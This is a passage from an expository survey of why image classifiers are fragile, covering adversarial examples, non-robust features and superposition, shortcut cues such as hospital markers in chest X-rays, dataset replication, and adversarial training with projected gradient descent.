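Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar effect without altering any images. He trained a network briefly, used it to label the CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, with their wrong labels. A new network trained on these classified 49.7 percent of the ordinary test images correctly. In another experiment, a digit classifier assigned digits to pictures of clothing, and a network trained on those pictures and labels recognised 91 percent of real handwritten digits. Wallace concluded that a trained network's errors reveal how it classifies images, and that a second network can learn to classify the same way from those errors.

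In the next-class experiment, however, a fixed rule chose the labels, so the first network could influence the second only through the alterations. What the second network copied also worked on real photographs. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) therefore accepted the description of this as copying, provided that the network copies useful features.

The most direct challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He changed the attack to fool one network while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, still gave the correct label. This steers the attack away from any pattern the networks share. He then repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of attack. The figures are for an L2 budget of 2.5, five times the original budget.

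| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network it was made for | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Fools a newly trained network with the same target label | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Retrained network gives the correct label | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Retrained network gives the next class instead | 27.3% | 70.8% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's images learned to call birds "cat", as a person would. His alterations taught it nothing useful, yet they fooled the original network almost every time. So adversarial examples without any useful pattern also exist, and an attacker can find them at will. Engstrom and colleagues agreed and said they had never meant to rule this out. They added that these examples hardly transfer to other networks, as their account of transfer predicts. Protecting a network from both kinds of attack would require removing the useful non-robust features that the ordinary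 attack exploits and the quirks that attacks like Nakkiran's exploit.

Nakkiran also built a dataset in which no direction is fragile. Every image is all black or all white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10 percent of the labels are wrong. A linear rule could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But a network trained until it fitted 99.9 percent of the 10,000 labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so the fragility here came entirely from memorising the wrong labels.

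His objection to the formal definition is harder to answer. He called it vacuous because every distribution has non-robust features in this sense. For example, the tilted classifier from earlier had the score $x_1 + 100x_2$, where $x_1$ gives the class and $x_2$ is always close to zero. The score is useful, and a tiny change to $x_2$ reverses it, so it counts as a useful, non-robust feature even though $x_2$ predicts nothing. The relabelling experiment can distinguish such cases from those where the non-robust part is predictive. An attack on this classifier would change $x_2$ but leave $x_1$ matching the old class, so a second classifier trained on the relabelled results would do no better than chance on ordinary inputs. The networks in the experiment did far better than chance, so the directions they had learned to use must contain real information about the label.

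In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined whether such information should be called a "feature". They reasoned that a truly useful feature should help under any sensible training method, so they tested three methods that do not use labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to respond similarly to different versions of the same picture. Masked image modelling teaches it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier with labels to identify the picture's class from the network's output.

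Li's group built one dataset from the features of a robust network and another from those of a standard network, using the companion experiment's method rather than the relabelled images. For each training method, they divided the accuracy with each dataset by the accuracy with ordinary images. For contrastive learning on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 0.79 with the robust features and 0.43 with the non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the ratios were 0.78 and 0.07. Training with labels gave 0.88 and 0.65 on the same data. Adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same.

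These results limit the explanation of transfer, since two networks evidently need similar training as well as similar data to share their weaknesses. They are less convincing as evidence that the features are unreal. Each image in the non-robust dataset looks like the unrelated photograph it was made from, and only a faint pattern matches its label. A method that learns without labels will mostly represent the image's dominant content, which here is unrelated to the label, so the test itself causes some of the drop. The faint patterns still meet the definition, which requires only that they predict the labels of real photographs.

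### More features than dimensions

Other researchers look for the cause of this fragility in how a network stores what it has learned. They define a feature as a property, such as "has fur", that a layer represents as a direction in the space of its units' values. A layer with $n$ units can have at most $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent more features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference, meaning that activating one feature also slightly activates others. Interference seldom causes errors on ordinary data if each feature is absent from most inputs.

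Suppose that a layer with two units must represent the evidence for five classes, in the order cat, dog, bird, ship and truck. Two units make a plane, and the five directions are spread around it at intervals of 72 degrees. The layer adds five arrows, each as long as the evidence for its class. The score of class $j$ is the length of the total along that class's direction:

$$s_j = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \cos\theta_{ij}$$

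Here $a_i$ is the evidence for class $i$, and $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the directions for classes $i$ and $j$. The cosine of this angle is 0.31 for neighbouring classes and −0.81 for the rest. Suppose an image has evidence of 1 for "cat" and 0.3 for every other class, and an attacker wants the network to answer "dog".

| | Cat | Dog | Bird | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
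| Score before | 0.70 | 0.22 | −0.57 | −0.57 | 0.22 |
| Attacker's change | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.16 | 0 | −0.16 |
| Evidence after | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Score after | 0.46 | 0.46 | −0.17 | −0.57 | −0.18 |

The most efficient attack changes the evidence for each class in proportion to how much further its direction points towards "dog" than towards "cat". The biggest changes are to the evidence for birds and trucks, which is irrelevant to whether the image shows a cat or a dog. A change with an L2 norm of 0.26 makes the cat and dog scores equal, although the evidence for a cat is still more than twice the evidence for a dog. With five units, every class could have its own direction, and the scores would be equal only when the evidence was too. Making them equal would then take a change of 0.49, and the resulting image would really be halfway between a cat and a dog.

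Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them. If $W$ is the matrix of weights and $b$ a list of offsets, the network computes

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each feature the network has learned has a column of $W$ with a length of about 1, so the sum of all the squared weights is roughly the number of learned features. Dividing that sum by the 20 units gives the number of features per unit, and any value above 1 means superposition.

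Gorton and Lewis could not directly set how many features a network packs in, but they could control how often each feature appears in the data. Networks pack in more features when each one is rarer. They trained 30 networks, with each feature present between 10 and 100 percent of the time, and attacked them with changes a tenth as long as a typical input. The error from an attack grew with the amount of superposition, except for a dip where the network arranges its features in opposite pairs. Making features rarer also changes the data, which complicates the comparison, but Gorton and Lewis expected this to make the networks trained on rarer features look more robust.

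They then tested the reverse effect by training the toy networks adversarially, which made them more robust and also lowered the number of features per unit for the same data. In one pair they examined closely, the standard network had about twice as much interference as the robust one. However, some robust networks withstood attacks better than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the feature directions must matter too.

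For ResNet18, a real network, the evidence is indirect because nobody knows the full list of its features. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild a layer's values from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions. More superposition should make the values harder to rebuild. The autoencoders did rebuild the layers of adversarially trained networks more accurately, and larger training budgets gave lower error. A many-step attack also raised the number of active entries in the last stage from 126 to 351. But a single-step attack raised it only to 128, so an attack doesn't have to activate many extra features there.

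The error could also be lower because adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which would leave less to reconstruct and reduce superposition as a side effect. The ResNet18 experiment changed robustness and measured a proxy for superposition, so it can't show that superposition makes real networks fragile. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge this gap but still think superposition may be the main cause.

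In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, first released in October 2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues make a narrower claim and test it more precisely. In their toy task the correct class is the one with the most evidence, so they can check whether an attack has changed the true answer. They worked out the most efficient attack from the directions, as in the table above, and compared it with the one projected gradient descent found. The similarity between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 units and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 units, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When there were as many units as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

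Their account also predicts that how well attacks transfer between two networks depends on whether the networks arrange their directions alike. When the evidence for different classes was independent in the training data, the arrangement was left to chance, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. When classes tended to occur together in a fixed cyclic order, networks with different starting weights converged on nearly the same arrangement, and 98 percent of attacks transferred.

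Stevinson's group also varied the number of dimensions in an image classifier, which Gorton and Lewis could not do. They put a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. An attack that changed the network's answer from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as predicted from the overlaps between the class directions. Across attacks on CIFAR-10, predicted and actual side effects had a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had 10, one for each class. Networks without a narrow layer showed the same pattern when a strong penalty on large weights limited their representations to a few dimensions.

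The correlation describes the form of an attack, not how easily it succeeds. It is also only 0.16, so overlap between class directions explains little of what an attack does. An ordinary ten-class network has far more than ten dimensions before its output, so its class directions need not overlap. Stevinson and colleagues therefore conclude that superposition is sufficient for fragility but not necessary. They disagree with Ilyas's group, who treat robustness as a property of a pattern in the data, given a set of allowed changes. In the superposition account, robustness depends on what else the network represents in the same direction, so one network may represent a pattern robustly and another may not. The two accounts are still compatible, since a network could store useful faint patterns in overlapping directions. Gorton and Lewis suggest that this explains the relabelling result, but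 they did not run that experiment.

### Do people respond to the same patterns?

If the patterns are really in the photographs, people might be able to detect them too. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, suspected that noise specific to each network hides them. For each of 200 photographs, they averaged the perturbations made against 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph per network. Outlines appeared in the averages, such as the shape of a shark. For one type of attack, people who saw only the averaged perturbation picked the right class out of 20 in 80.7 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent for guessing. When the perturbations were rescaled to equal size, the averaged ones also cut the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8 to 13.2 percent, while those from a single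 network cut it to 63.3 percent.

Any wrong label counted as a success in these attacks, and the perturbations were mostly a negative of the object already in the picture. Such a perturbation works by reducing the contrast of visible features, whereas the relabelling experiment added a faint trace of another class.

Some experiments test whether an added perturbation also influences people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* tested 38 people, who saw photographs for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog. The researchers had altered the photographs to fool ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each network that imitates the blur of the human eye. Each pixel value changed by up to 32 levels out of 255, which is easy to see but does not change what the picture shows.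 As a control, they turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength but made it almost harmless to networks.

People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report what appear to be the same data and give the increase as 4 to 9 percentage points, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.66. In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. For all three pairs of classes, they chose the class the image had been altered towards more often than chance, which damage to the image alone would not explain.

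Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 levels. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and said which looked more like a given class. In the most informative experiment, the photograph belonged to neither of the classes it was altered towards. For example, one version of an omelette was altered towards "cat" and the other towards a different class, and people had to say which looked more like a cat. People's answers for the same pair depended on which class the question named, so they were not simply picking the clearer or less distorted image. Averaged over all sizes of change, they chose the version that the networks favoured about 56 percent of the time.

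With changes of only 2 levels, people agreed with the attack 52 percent of the time, which was reliably above chance. But a network that had played no part in making the images agreed 85.3 percent of the time. The design of the attacked network also mattered. People compared images made with a convolutional network to images made with a network based on self-attention, the mechanism used in transformers. They judged the self-attention images to be more like the target class a little over 60 percent of the time. The perturbations in those images followed the edges of objects more closely.

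People therefore do use these patterns, but give them very little weight. The earlier study had suggested that feedback connections in the brain, which need time to act, might protect people from the patterns' influence when they can look for longer. The side-by-side experiments show that some influence remains even without a time limit, at least when people can't choose an answer from the main subject of the picture alone.

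## Why do networks fail on new inputs that nobody tampered with?

Networks fail even when no attacker has searched for a change that exploits them, for example on data from a new hospital, images from a different camera or a photo of a cow on a beach. Part of the explanation, as before, is that training lowers the average loss over the training distribution but does not determine the network's outputs elsewhere. Those outputs depend on the network's architecture, on the cues that happened to predict the label in training, and sometimes on its random starting weights.

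### Far from the data

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each hidden unit either outputs zero or passes its input through, and the points where units switch divide the input space into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every class score is a linear function of the input. The outermost regions extend to infinity, so their linear functions still apply at any distance from the training examples.

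Suppose that a small network tells cherries from plums by their diameter $x$ in centimetres, and that all the training fruit measured between 1 and 5 cm. The network has two hidden units, and the difference between its two scores is

$$s_{\text{plum}} - s_{\text{cherry}} = -2 + 2\max(0,\,x-2) - 1.5\max(0,\,x-4)$$

The softmax turns this difference into a probability.

| Diameter | Score difference | Probability of "plum" |
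|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | −2 | 12% |
| 3 cm | 0 | 50% |
| 4 cm | 2 | 88% |
| 5 cm | 2.5 | 92% |
| 20 cm | 10 | 99.995% |

The network is more confident when it labels a 20 cm pumpkin a plum than when it classifies any real plum. Beyond 4 cm, the score difference rises by 0.5 per centimetre, and nothing in the training data makes it level off.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a general version. Take almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The regions are convex and there are finitely many of them, so the scaled input eventually enters one region and stays there. In that region the score of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ contains the slopes and $a_k$ is a constant. If $k$ is the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$, its probability is

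$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l \ne k} e^{\,\alpha (v_l - v_k)\cdot x \,+\, a_l - a_k}}$$

Every exponent falls without limit as $\alpha$ grows, so the probability approaches 1. The proof requires that no two classes have identical slopes in that region, and identical slopes would be unlikely in a trained network. The effect comes from the architecture. A network whose units respond only near a learned centre instead gives all classes nearly equal probability far from its data.

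Pixel values have a maximum, so images cannot be scaled up indefinitely and the theorem does not apply directly to them. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how much they had to scale up images of random noise before a network reached 99.9 percent confidence in some class. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they forced the scaled pixels back into the permitted range, almost all of these images still got more than 95 percent confidence. Without any scaling, the CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95 percent on its own test images, 80 percent on photographs of house numbers and 83 percent on noise. Its confidence on the house numbers and noise should have been far lower, since none of those images belonged to any of its ten classes.

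Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied that loss of confidence by training image and text networks on eight datasets and testing them on shifted inputs, such as noisy photographs, sketches, and reviews by different customers. The more easily a simple classifier could tell the new inputs from the training data, the closer the network's outputs came to one constant answer. This was roughly the best answer a network could give without using its input, which for ten equally common classes is a probability of 10 percent for each.

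Kang's group attributes this to the trained weights, which respond strongly only to the few directions that training inputs use. Unfamiliar inputs mostly lie outside those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's fixed offsets determine the output. Scaling an input up enlarges the signal instead, so the two results are compatible. The drift towards caution is only a tendency, though. As Kang's group added speckled noise to photographs, a network that estimated people's ages moved away from the constant answer and guessed higher ages. They suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

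### Cues that stop working

If uneven texture did stand in for wrinkles, it was a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the situations the network is meant for. Like the non-robust features of the previous section, shortcuts improve the test score. But they are often easy for people to see, and an ordinary change of scene can make them stop predicting the label.

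Networks can fail when an object appears against an unusual background. If most training photographs of cows show grass, grass is good evidence for "cow". *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) illustrates this with a commercial image-recognition service that labelled cows correctly on an alpine pasture but missed or mislabelled them on a beach. *Generalization in neural networks* (Rohlfs, 2022) gives a similar example of a lion on a city block, which people recognise at once but some popular models misclassify.

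Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) studied texture as a shortcut within the object itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface appearance of another, to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture came from different classes. One had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and a ResNet-50 network classified it as an Indian elephant with 64 percent confidence. Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time, compared with 22.1 percent for ResNet-50 and between 17 and 43 percent for three other convolutional networks.

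Texture is an effective cue on ImageNet. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain most objects' outlines, still had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70 percent of the test images. Geirhos's group repainted the whole training set in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. On these images the small-patch network reached only 10 percent. When shape and texture conflicted, an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose shape in 81 percent of the pictures. The architecture can therefore learn to use shape, but training on ordinary ImageNet does little to encourage it.

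For several years researchers widely accepted that these networks prefer texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the conflicting pictures made that result more likely. The repainting spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and it carried over colours and bits of outline from the second image. The people in the experiment also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to judge by shape.

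Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time, rather than setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. Smoothing away texture left a standard ResNet-50 with 80 percent of its original accuracy. Cutting the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, which destroys the overall outline, left 83 percent. A 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels, left only 28 percent, while people kept 76 percent. With a more modern training recipe, the same architecture kept 62 percent.

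The comparison between cues is not entirely fair because the treatments differ in strength. By the paper's measures, smoothing of this kind leaves about half of the texture, while the finer shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates sharp edges between pieces that no training image contained. Still, in both experiments a standard network depended heavily on small local patterns and much less on the overall outline, although the two accounts differ on whether to call those patterns texture.

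### The pneumonia classifier

People who rely on a network may not notice that it uses a shortcut. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They had 158,323 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The rate of pneumonia was 34.2 percent at Mount Sinai, 1.2 percent at the NIH and 1.0 percent in Indiana.

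They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had the following results on patients it had not seen.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH mixed | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
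| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The score on the mixed set is far higher than the score at either hospital alone. A Mount Sinai patient was nearly thirty times as likely to have pneumonia as a patient at the other hospital, so a network can rank most patients in the mixed set correctly just by recognising the hospital. A rule that ranked patients by hospital alone had an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to recognise the hospital identified the source of more than 99.9 percent of the X-rays from these two hospitals, partly from details such as the labels that mark the left or right side of the body.

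To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech's group drew new training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from the training hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the network scored higher on new patients from the training hospitals, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana because it came from a cue that worked only at the training hospitals.

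The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. The networks trained at a single hospital did clearly worse at each other's hospitals, but in Indiana they did only slightly worse than at the hospital where they were trained, and that difference could be due to chance. A network may lose accuracy even on X-rays from the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that a COVID-19 classifier had an AUC of 0.76 on test X-rays from the collection it was trained on, but 0.67 on a second collection from the same institution. The two collections overlapped in time, but the second continued for almost a year longer.

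### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In the hospital case, the shortcut was a correct way to solve the training task, and any network that ignored the hospital would have scored worse on the mixed test set. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar conflict in a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. In cases like these, every well-trained network should learn much the same shortcut.

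Networks trained in the same way often have different faults. D'Amour and colleagues attribute this to underspecification, meaning that a training procedure can produce many networks that score equally well on new data from the training distribution. The procedure selects only for that score, so it can't favor a network that relies on the right cue over one that doesn't.

Chance can decide which input a classifier relies on, as an example with two inputs shows. Suppose $x_1$ describes an animal's shape and $x_2$ its background, and in all the training data both are +1 for cows and −1 for camels. The classifier computes $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and answers "cow" if the result is positive. Because the inputs are always equal, the loss has the same slope for both weights, so every step of gradient descent changes them by the same amount. Their sum grows until the classifier is right on all the training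 data, but the difference $w_1 - w_2$ keeps its random starting value.

If every cow is now in the desert and every camel is on grass, then $x_2 = -x_1$ and the score becomes $(w_1 - w_2)\,x_1$. The classifier gets every animal right if $w_1$ started out larger than $w_2$, and every animal wrong if it started out smaller. Two classifiers with identical training data and perfect test scores can therefore give opposite answers for every animal. Adding a few cows in the desert to the training data would help, but adding more data from the same source would not.

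Real networks are less extreme. To look for the effect, D'Amour and colleagues trained several copies of a network that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. They then compared the copies on stress tests, which probe a particular property, such as performance on noisy images or on one group of patients. They report that copies with equivalent ordinary test scores scored differently on the stress tests in every application they tried, including photographs, medical images, text and health records. This differs from the hospital case, where a shift should lower all the copies' scores together.

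It also means that a classifier can behave better without losing accuracy. In the cow example, at least one classifier with a perfect test score also behaves well, whereas avoiding the hospital shortcut lowers the score on the mixed set.

### Collecting ImageNet again

The new hospital and the desert are obvious changes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) instead tried to rebuild the ImageNet test set without changing anything. Their set, mentioned earlier as a check on the i.i.d. assumption, took its images from the photo site Flickr, the original source, and from a similar period. They showed paid online workers grids of 48 candidate images with the original instructions and asked them to select those containing a given object. At least ten workers judged each image. The grids also included images from the old test set, to measure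 how often workers selected them. The researchers then picked ten new images per class with a matching spread of selection rates and checked them by hand, which gave a final set of 10,000 images.

Every model did worse on the new images. AlexNet fell from 56.5 to 44.0 percent and the best model from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. Across all the models, accuracy on the new set followed a nearly straight line:

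$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

The group did the same for CIFAR-10 with 2,000 new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points, and the slope of the line was 1.69.

The scores could be lower because of chance variation in the choice of images, years of tuning that fitted the models to the old test images, or some difference between the two distributions. Chance variation is too small, since with 10,000 images it accounts for about one point either way. If tuning were the cause, later models should lose more on new images because they came after more of it. The ranking would then change, and each point gained on the old test would bring less than a point on the new one. But the ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test brought more than a point on the new one. The remaining explanation is some difference between the two distributions.

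Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this argument cannot rule out that tuning caused the same loss in every model. Rohlfs suggests that popular ImageNet models overfit by a large and stable amount, causing errors on at least 20 percent of test cases. But a gap in accuracy between training images and separately collected test images also reflects any difference in how people collected the two sets, so its size alone cannot show that overfitting is the cause.

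The choice of images clearly mattered. The researchers built two more test sets from the same pool of candidates, using stricter rules.

| Rule for choosing images | Average share of workers who selected them | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

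The average share for the old test set was 71 percent. All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website, yet accuracy varies by 14 points between them, about as much as among all the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet.

Later work explained much of the drop. With only about ten workers per image, a measured selection rate is noisy, so some candidate images matched the old ones in measured clarity only by chance. The matched set was therefore harder than intended. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) estimated that correcting for this leaves only 3.6 of the 11.7 points they measured unexplained. This makes the models look less sensitive to small changes in procedure. It also strengthens the case against benchmark overfitting, because there is much less of a drop left for overfitting to explain.

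The ranking stays steady, and the old score is a good guide to the new one, because the new images differ mainly in how hard they are and a better model copes better with hard images in general. Recht's group show that a straight-line pattern of this kind arises if each image has a difficulty and each model has a single level of skill. Underspecification can still appear in a stress test that isolates one cue, because models with the same overall skill may depend on that cue to very different degrees.

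### Noise, blur and snow

Ordinary damage to an image can also make a network fail. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied fifteen kinds of damage to the ImageNet test photographs, each at five levels of severity. They included random noise, several kinds of blur, artificial snow, frost and fog, and the blocky artefacts of file compression. The rules forbid training on these corruptions, so the benchmark measures how well a network handles unfamiliar damage. ResNets were much more accurate than AlexNet, but they lost almost as much accuracy to corruption, relative to each network's accuracy on clean images.

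A network that resists one kind of distortion may not resist another. The network that Geirhos's group trained on repainted images handled noise, altered contrast and most other distortions better than an ordinary network, even though it had not been trained on any of them. But it performed worse on blurred images. The researchers suggest that repainting had filled the training images with fine detail, which blurring removes.

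### Is this the same weakness that attackers exploit?

Random noise offers a direct link between ordinary errors and adversarial ones. Suppose that a decision boundary is flat and lies at a distance $d$ from a photograph, and that we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. That part also has standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels there are. If noise causes an error with probability $\mu$, then

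$$d = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the same function as in the formula for high-dimensional spheres. Take a colour image 224 pixels square and clearly visible noise with $\sigma = 0.1$. If the network misclassifies one noisy copy in a hundred, the boundary is only 0.23 away from the original, while the noise itself has a length of about 39. Spread evenly over the image, a change of length 0.23 is less than a sixth of a brightness level per value.

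Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) built their case on this relation in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. For curved boundaries, a theorem about Gaussian distributions gives the same expression as an upper limit on the typical distance to the nearest error, measured from a noisy copy rather than from the clean photograph. On real image classifiers, they found that the distances from clean photographs roughly followed the formula for flat boundaries. They concluded that small adversarial changes and errors in noise are two forms of one weakness, and that a real improvement in one should come with an improvement in the other. On this view, it isn't surprising that attackers find errors so close to clean photographs, because networks fail in noise often enough that the errors have to be about that close.

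The argument concerns noise around a given photograph and does not cover a new hospital or a cow on a beach. Recht and colleagues tested one adversarially trained network on their new CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy lay almost exactly on the line through the ordinary models, so its resistance to small perturbations gave it no extra protection against this shift. One network is weak evidence, but Taori and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, which evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Robustness to artificial changes, including noise, simulated weather and attacks, often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but did not close the gap.

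The findings of Ford's group and Taori's group are therefore compatible. Noise and small attacks both test how close the decision boundary lies to a photograph. A natural shift can move an image far in pixel space and replace the cues the network depends on, in which case a wide margin around the old photographs helps little.

Failures on untampered and adversarial inputs also look different inside a network. When Kang and colleagues attacked a digit classifier with the fast gradient sign method, its outputs moved further from the cautious constant answer than they were on ordinary digits, and the signal in its layers grew instead of shrinking. They guess that the attack pushes the image in the few directions to which the weights respond most strongly. Hein's group also found that their CIFAR-10 network's confidence averaged 74 to 80 percent on photographs from other datasets, but practically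 100 percent on adversarial images.

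## Can the fragility be trained away?

Ordinary training measures the loss only on the original training images. One remedy, adversarial training, measures it on altered versions, each changed within a fixed limit to be as hard as possible for the current network to classify. This has become the standard defence against small perturbations, but the best networks still misclassify about a quarter of attacked images on the main benchmark.

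### Training on the worst nearby image

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

$L$ is the loss on one image and $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes, for example every change with an L-infinity norm of at most $\varepsilon$. The inner maximisation is an attack that searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. If training brought the worst-case loss close to zero, hardly any allowed change could make the network misclassify images from the training distribution.

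Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry's group approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps of the fast gradient sign method instead of one large one. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, sets out the usual procedure:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value.
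3. Move each value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Cut back any value that is now more than $\varepsilon$ from the original or outside the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often 10 or 20 times.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the cutting back, or projection, one update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

For the same three-pixel cat (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.04$, the random start might be (0.27, 0.48, 0.85). As with the fast gradient sign method, each step brightens the first pixel, darkens the third and leaves the second unchanged. The first step gives (0.31, 0.48, 0.81). The first pixel is now 0.11 above its original value, so the projection returns it to 0.30. After one more update the image is (0.30, 0.48, 0.80), and no further step can raise the loss. The probability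 of "cat" has fallen only from 0.56 to 0.54, so the attack fails within this budget.

Training then uses the altered image with its original label. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions. If $\delta$ is the exact maximiser, the slope of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights is the slope of the ordinary loss at $x+\delta$. ReLU networks do not meet the theorem's conditions and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

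PGD might also miss changes to an image that raise the loss much more than the ones it finds. To look for them, Mądry's group restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attacks ended at many different points, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. This suggests that other attacks that follow the gradient won't do much better, although it doesn't rule out an isolated point with a far higher loss.

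On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network was tested against attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255. It classified 87.3 percent of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2 percent for an ordinary network of the same design. Its accuracy fell to 56.1 percent under a single-step attack, 50.0 percent under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8 percent under 20 steps. Handwritten digits were much easier. Accuracy was still 89.3 percent under the strongest attack, even though pixels could change by 30 percent of the range from black to white.

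Network size also mattered. When the researchers trained very small digit classifiers against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, even though the same designs were accurate after ordinary training. A boundary that stays some distance from every image has to be more complicated than one that only separates the images. This fits Bubeck and Sellke's result that smooth fits require more parameters.

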